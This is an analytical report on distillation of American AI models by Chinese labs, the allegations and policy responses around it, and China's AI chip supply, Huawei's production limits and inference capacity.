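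## Training on a stronger model's answers

A lab can keep its research secret, but its customers have to see its model's answers, which make good training data. Developers call training on a stronger model's answers "distillation". In the original, stricter sense, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so their rivals have to learn from the finished text.

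### How distillation works

A developer starts with prompts that require the skill it wants to teach, such as repairing faulty software, and collects the teacher's answers. It discards the bad ones, which is easiest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. It then fine-tunes the student by training it to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it earlier did with ordinary text. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the student works on problems itself.

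Fine-tuning makes the reinforcement learning much easier. Under DeepSeek's GRPO method, a model that gets all 16 attempts at a problem wrong learns nothing from it, because none beats the average. A model already fine-tuned on good solutions is more likely to get some attempts right.

In a small case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

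Unlike most kinds of spillover, distillation favours followers, because a leader has no rival with a stronger model to learn from. OpenAI can distil its own unreleased models into cheaper ones, but it must first pay to train the unreleased models.

Distillation is especially attractive to a lab that has money but can't buy enough chips. The developer of the stronger model supplies the chips that produce its answers, so buying those answers is a way to rent American compute by the token. Nathan Lambert makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The argument fits DeepSeek in 2026, when the company had more money than it could spend on chips.

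### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

DeepSeek has measured how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained R1-Zero from its V3 model by reinforcement learning alone. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

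DeepSeek then used R1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. According to Epoch AI, the training data contained 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. A single H100 running at a quarter of its rated speed would take five weeks.

The table gives the scores. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

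| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within 10 points of R1 on every test. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

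Epoch AI found that distillation from R1 reduced the initial training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Neither figure includes the compute used to train R1.

Part of the difference comes from the way scores convert into compute. If a score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the saving depends on how steep that rise is:

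compute saving = 10^(points gained by distillation ÷ points normally gained from ten times the compute)

Suppose distillation adds 15 points on each of two tests. If ten times the compute normally adds 5 points on the first test, matching distillation's gain with compute alone would take a thousand times as much. If ten times the compute normally adds 20 points on the second, it would take less than six times as much.

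The tests also differ in how much knowledge they require. A small model can learn the procedure for solving a MATH problem from examples, but GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge too, and a few billion tokens of answers can't supply much of that. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on questions that depend on recall.

### The gain across many tests

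Broader comparisons suggest a several-fold saving. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters. A saving in tokens or parameters doesn't necessarily mean an equal saving in compute, so Epoch AI's estimate that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold is only a weak guess.

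At the growth rates used earlier to estimate the lag, a fourfold gain in efficiency equals about seven months of progress. If Epoch AI's guess is right and a Chinese lab has no substitute for American models, losing access to them could therefore set the lab back by as much time as it now trails by.

A distilled model can be only so much smaller than its teacher before it loses abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. A leading lab can also choose not to release its strongest model, so that rivals can't train on its answers.

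Reinforcement learning is probably the most important limit. A model has to learn from its own attempts, so a lab can't buy them from a rival, and producing them takes most of the compute. Lambert adds that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a lab needs experiments to find out which data helps. But he doesn't think a student has to stay behind its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that to distillation from Opus inside the company.

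### What the American labs allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the time R1 came out. A year later, on February 23, 2026, Anthropic made more detailed allegations against three Chinese labs in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. The token counts below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

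| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence that the labs were collecting answers, but Anthropic couldn't see how much those answers improved the labs' models. Anthropic also competes with the labs and supports export controls, and it complained that the labs' fast progress gives the false impression that the controls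 don't work.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. He thinks MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough of Claude's output to meaningfully improve the later stages of their models' training, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's total may matter more than he allows, because by his own assumption it was up to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion used to train Qwen to reason like R1. But DeepSeek's requests covered several tasks, including grading, and a model learns less from grades than from worked solutions.

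In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports both claims in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked in November about its use of American models.

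When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

### Washington joins in

In April, the White House accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). It later said that Moonshot had used illicitly obtained American data to train Kimi K3 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*).

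In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

The details the agencies published don't fully support that conclusion. Most of the models they list as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so their outputs could have helped train only later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The agencies also inferred that distillation was central from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but neither shows how much distillation improved the models, which Just Security notes outsiders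 can hardly measure.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers, and they recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

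According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the administration had not added any company to the Entity List because of distillation. American firms need a licence to supply organisations on that list, which already included Z.ai. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets distillation.

Specialists are more cautious than Congress about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. *Distillation Ain't What It Used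 To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps a model begin to reason but is not the main driver of Chinese progress.

The R1 experiment fits those judgements better than it fits the agencies' claim. DeepSeek showed that a few billion tokens can transfer a great deal of mathematical skill to an existing model. A Chinese lab still has to build that model and run its own reinforcement learning.

### A second chokepoint

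Distillation is a shortcut that favours the side with fewer chips, and the argument that chips are the lasting advantage assumes that no such shortcut exists. If Chinese labs rely on distillation to keep up, the few companies that own the strongest models control a second chokepoint, and the compute gap would matter more if they blocked distillation. These companies are all American, so Washington would not need the Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation that it needs to restrict chips.

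Tighter safeguards seem to slow Chinese labs somewhat. Anthropic introduced new ones in October, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that such measures had slowed the company's work. Another source partly blamed them for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot reportedly responded by switching to models from Google and Meta. Safeguards therefore work only if every company with a strong model adopts them, including those trying to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

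Developers can also use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that the best of them are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT in that role. That helps smaller developers more than Moonshot, which makes some of the strongest open models itself. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

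Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because extracting answers on a large scale takes advanced chips. Fine-tuning on those answers takes few chips, however. A thousand H100s would need less than four days to train a model with 32 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The argument is stronger for training the original model before fine-tuning and for running reinforcement learning afterward, because both take many chips.

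### Should Washington restrict access?

One argument for restricting distillation is fairness, since OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the research and their terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. Another is security. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that Chinese military and public security applications already use models built partly by distillation, and that these models may lack the original models' safeguards. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that restrictions would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely.

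Enforcement would be difficult and would burden ordinary customers. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and expects limits on chip sales to have much more effect. A lab could stop selling direct access to its model and offer only its own finished products, but he doubts any leading lab will do this soon.

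American developers would also like to distil. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he would do nothing about Chinese distillation and suggested an American version of it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their answers this way. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's abilities through Kimi.

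Restrictions could also provoke retaliation. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign is preparation for export controls on models and algorithms.

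Cutting off access might also make Chinese labs more independent, because a lab that can no longer buy a stronger model's answers has more reason to produce its own data. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

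## How much compute China has and why it cannot quickly make more

A Chinese lab that wants to depend less on American models has to produce more of its own training data, which takes chips. No public record shows how many chips China has, so analysts estimate the number from customs records, company accounts and satellite images.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. The estimate is based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, and it assigns each chip to the country where it ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

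| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is 14% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Counting only chips inside China, the share falls to 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

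A companion estimate at ChinaTalk, based on the compute needed to train and run China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so some of that agreement may be luck. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That equals 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

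Huawei accounts for 78% of the compute from Chinese designers, followed by Alibaba with about 70,000 H100e and Cambricon with 44,000. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of rated computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, because official Nvidia sales had stopped. But many of Huawei's chips contain memory from Korea and processors that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a proxy, so the 904,000 figure overstates what China can make by itself.

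### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that three were running.

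Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

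The gap between the largest sites is thus about twice the sevenfold gap between the countries. This matters because a company can train a larger model when more of its chips are in one place. Horinger is now about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. If the largest site keeps growing at the same pace, Horinger will then be less than 3% of its size.

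### What H100e leaves out

China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100e because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. But H100e understates how many users the H20s can serve. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 has very fast memory, so it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

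Chinese chips tend to reach less of their rated speed than Nvidia's because their software is less mature. Measuring China's stock in H100e understates its capacity for inference on H20s and overstates its capacity for training on Ascends.

### Designing and printing the processor

Huawei has to design its chips around what Chinese factories can make. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, runs at about 1 petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. In 4-bit arithmetic, which many newer systems use for inference, it reaches 2 petaflops, against 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in speed per dollar is smaller, about 3.4-fold, if the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000.

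ASML's most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines because its wavelength is short. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy them, so it uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will be unable to go beyond the "5-nanometre" class before then.

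As a result, SMIC fits fewer transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same area. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase its density by about 20%, but TSMC is also improving, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last through 2030.

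Huawei could compensate with larger processors, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good pieces, or dies, is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² to illustrate how the share of working dies falls as dies get larger. If 70% of the phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At that defect rate, 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work. The 70% is an assumption, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show why Huawei would accept a smaller processor, since it can use about twice as much of the silicon it prints.

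### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than any other component. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and their HBM is about two generations behind the best foreign memory.

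The shortage explains why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR probably uses ordinary low-power memory, which CXMT can already make in large amounts. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. The 950DT is meant for writing the answer and has HBM that is two and a half times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support.

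| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These add up to 1.5 million chips, the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Only 16% of them use Chinese HBM.

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But a chip is finished about five months after its memory enters the factory, and Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers want the same memory.

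### Packaging and software

The packaging plant mounts the processor dies and HBM side by side on a base of dense wiring. Huawei's earlier plan relied on packaging for most of its improvement up to 2028. It aimed to make chips four times as fast over two generations. SMIC's next process makes them only 1.2 times as fast, so larger packages with more silicon would have had to provide most of the remaining factor of 3.3.

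Larger packages are harder to assemble, and each failure wastes more good silicon and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes in one calculation that a fifth of Huawei's past packages failed. Even so, packaging is one of China's strengths, because foreign chip companies have sent this work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades.

Software determines how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. In tests by SemiAnalysis, the same rack of Nvidia chips generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly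 documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

This is probably the limit that Chinese companies can remove fastest. Removing it requires no foreign machines. Every lab that has to use Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can then fix, and scarce compute gives the labs a reason to help.

### How the gap reaches 25-fold

Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e and each 950 as about 0.5, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to roughly 870,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. The 950 is newer but counts for less, partly because its dies are smaller. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e.

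- Nvidia makes 5.9 ÷ 1.5 = 3.9 times as many chips.
- An average Nvidia chip is worth 3.9 H100e and an average Huawei chip 0.59, a ratio of 6.6.
- Multiplied together, these give a gap of about 26-fold, which Epoch AI rounds to 25.

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. To match Nvidia, Huawei would have to make 39 million of its current chips a year. If Huawei still accounts for 78% of Chinese production, China as a whole makes about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output. The US also has other suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

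### From scarce memory to weak chips

To estimate what China could sustain, Epoch AI also modelled the chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. It split the resulting gap with Nvidia into differences in usable memory and in compute per gigabyte of that memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |

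In 2026, memory accounts for most of the compute gap. By 2028, CXMT and XMC should be producing much more memory, but Nvidia will have moved to far faster chips, and Huawei will get less compute from each gigabyte than Nvidia does. Huawei could attach more processors to the same memory, but SMIC's limited output might then become the bottleneck.

In this scenario, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The 4% figure includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled and ordinary memory, so Huawei's share won't necessarily fall to 1%. Huawei has since announced a 960PR for 2027. If that chip also uses ordinary memory, as the 950PR probably does, Huawei could make considerably more H100e than in this scenario.

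Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 when measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic. Its chips will therefore be more competitive at serving users than the H100e totals imply.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is inconsistent with Epoch AI's main estimate of 880,000 H100e, because a hundred times that is 88 million, well above Nvidia's 2026 total. The claim is plausible only if initial production is much lower, such as the number of chips that Chinese HBM alone could support.

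### The case that Huawei is closer than it looks

Liang Wenfeng reportedly told DeepSeek's investors that Huawei's SuperPoD matched Nvidia's systems and that Huawei lacked only production capacity. A SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. With Ascend 950 chips, the SuperPoD does 4-bit arithmetic about 17 times as fast as the rack, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

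The two systems also connect their chips differently. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, and data travelling between distant chips must share links. This arrangement may suit mixture-of-experts models, because Huawei can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well this works.

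Liang was right about capacity. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. In September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Cunningham (2026) tested Liang's related claim that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia GB300. The claim holds up well for inference. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 produces about three times the output of Huawei's 950DT, and the two chips use about the same energy per token. For training, the GB300 does eight to ten times as much work as the 950DT, because training requires more arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Cunningham also calculated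 that the 16,000 Huawei chips Liang mentioned could handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its later-stage training.

DeepSeek has since supplied some evidence of its own. On December 1, 2026, it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips and said the chips were already handling a substantial part of the model's live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. The prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed most of that text and could reuse the results. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the reuse rate as 97.2%. At full load, each chip took in 929,600 prompt tokens a second but processed only 26,030 of them.

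These are DeepSeek's own figures for one of its smaller models. They show that Ascend chips can serve a popular product quickly. Serving models is what these chips do best, though, and the figures are little evidence of how well they train models.

China also has plenty of data-centre space for more chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. That is a 2.3-fold US lead, compared with sevenfold in AI compute, though the comparison is rough because the capacity figures cover all kinds of data centre. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. Cheap electricity makes it more affordable to run older chips such as the 910C, which uses about three times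 as much energy per token as the 950DT. But China needs more chips to take full advantage of its electricity.

### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, provides the best evidence that a large training run on domestic chips is possible. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training run took about 10²⁵ operations, or two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

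Meituan didn't name the chip, but said each one had less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers from this that it was probably Huawei's old 910B or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. It did not disclose what share of the chips' maximum speed it achieved or how much time it lost to failures. The finished model performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

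DeepSeek trained V4 partly on Huawei chips, according to Reuters, but neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which part of the training used them. DeepSeek may have used them only after the initial training, when much of the work is generating and scoring answers, which resembles inference.

Kimi K3 would be a harder test, since it probably took a little over twice as much compute as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Huawei 950DTs could complete the initial training in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days. Epoch AI expects more than six times that many 950DTs in 2026, so Huawei could supply the chips for one such run without much trouble. But the final run may use only a fifth of a project's compute, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most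 important training runs.

### Forecasts to 2030 and after

In September 2026, Huawei moved up its AI chip launches. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected 4-bit speed, so it should reach about 8 petaflops instead of about 4.

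This makes one of Epoch AI's earlier forecasts look too pessimistic about Huawei. Epoch expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's, based on 35 petaflops for Rubin and 2 for the 950. Rubin is only 4.4 times as fast as a chip with 8 petaflops. However, part of Huawei's gain comes from redesigning its processors for low-precision arithmetic, so the gain will help less with training that needs higher precision. It also does not increase the supply of HBM.

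In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new plans into account. They now expect Huawei's chips to become seven times as fast over two generations instead of four, but still think Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip speed and the total compute it produces.

Even if China expanded its memory production very quickly, Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at most about a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This estimate is rough, and Huawei has not announced the specifications of the chip it involves, but it would have to be too low by a factor of five or more to change the conclusion.

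The period after 2030 is much harder to predict, because Huawei plans to start stacking processor dies. With this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, Huawei aims by 2031 to match the transistor density of a "1.4-nanometre" process while using SMIC's much coarser one. Its 2026 phone chip, the first to use the technique, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and give off far more heat. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing dies before bonding them, and China can still buy most of the bonding machines. Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip.

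A Chinese EUV machine would matter more, because it would let SMIC print denser circuits. In a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a writer apparently from the AI Futures Project says China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because China might have EUV by then and American companies might run short of power. Neither is certain, but the state of China's present factories isn't enough to rule them out.

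## Where a compute shortage matters: frontier models or everyday use

A model several months behind the best can still answer customers' questions or write routine code. Critics of the idea that chips are the lasting advantage therefore argue that a compute shortage matters only in a race for the most capable model, and that China mostly has other goals.

A country might want to lead at the frontier, spread AI through its economy or strengthen its armed forces. A chip shortage makes it harder to lead at the frontier, because overtaking the leading lab takes chips for experiments, training and agents that do research. An older model is often good enough for economic and military uses, but those uses may need many chips for inference.

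### China's application-first strategy

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He said they particularly emphasize robots and other machines, where China can draw on its factories and electronics suppliers. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan granted that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

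Chan also said that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and adoption partly because they lack compute and capital. If so, their strategy is poor evidence that the shortage does little harm. Some companies also don't share Beijing's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Liang wanted to cut DeepSeek's lag to as little as three months.

His claim that much useful work doesn't need the best model is better supported. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, already divides his work this way, according to a Rest of World report that Huxiu drew on. He pays about $200 a month for models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which do around 90% of his tasks, and $500 for Claude and ChatGPT, which do the hardest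 planning and checking. His spending also shows why labs want to lead, since more than two-thirds of it goes to the American companies for about a tenth of the work.

### How many chips everyday use takes

Lennart Heim expected China to match American models despite its chip shortage, but he had argued before Chan's testimony that the shortage hurts wide use of AI. His *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI systems to "virtual employees". The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many.

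DeepSeek's figures for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT make it possible to estimate how many chips ordinary chat needs. DeepSeek reused so many earlier results that the average request left only about 2,760 tokens to process. One chip processes 26,030 new tokens a second, so it can read about nine such requests a second at full load, or 7.6 at 80% load. If 100 million people each sent 20 requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, they would send about 23,000 requests a second. Reading those requests would take roughly 3,000 chips at 80% load.

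Writing answers takes more chips than reading prompts, but DeepSeek did not publish the total output per chip. Even if writing took ten times as many chips as reading, the service would need about 34,000 chips, a tenth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

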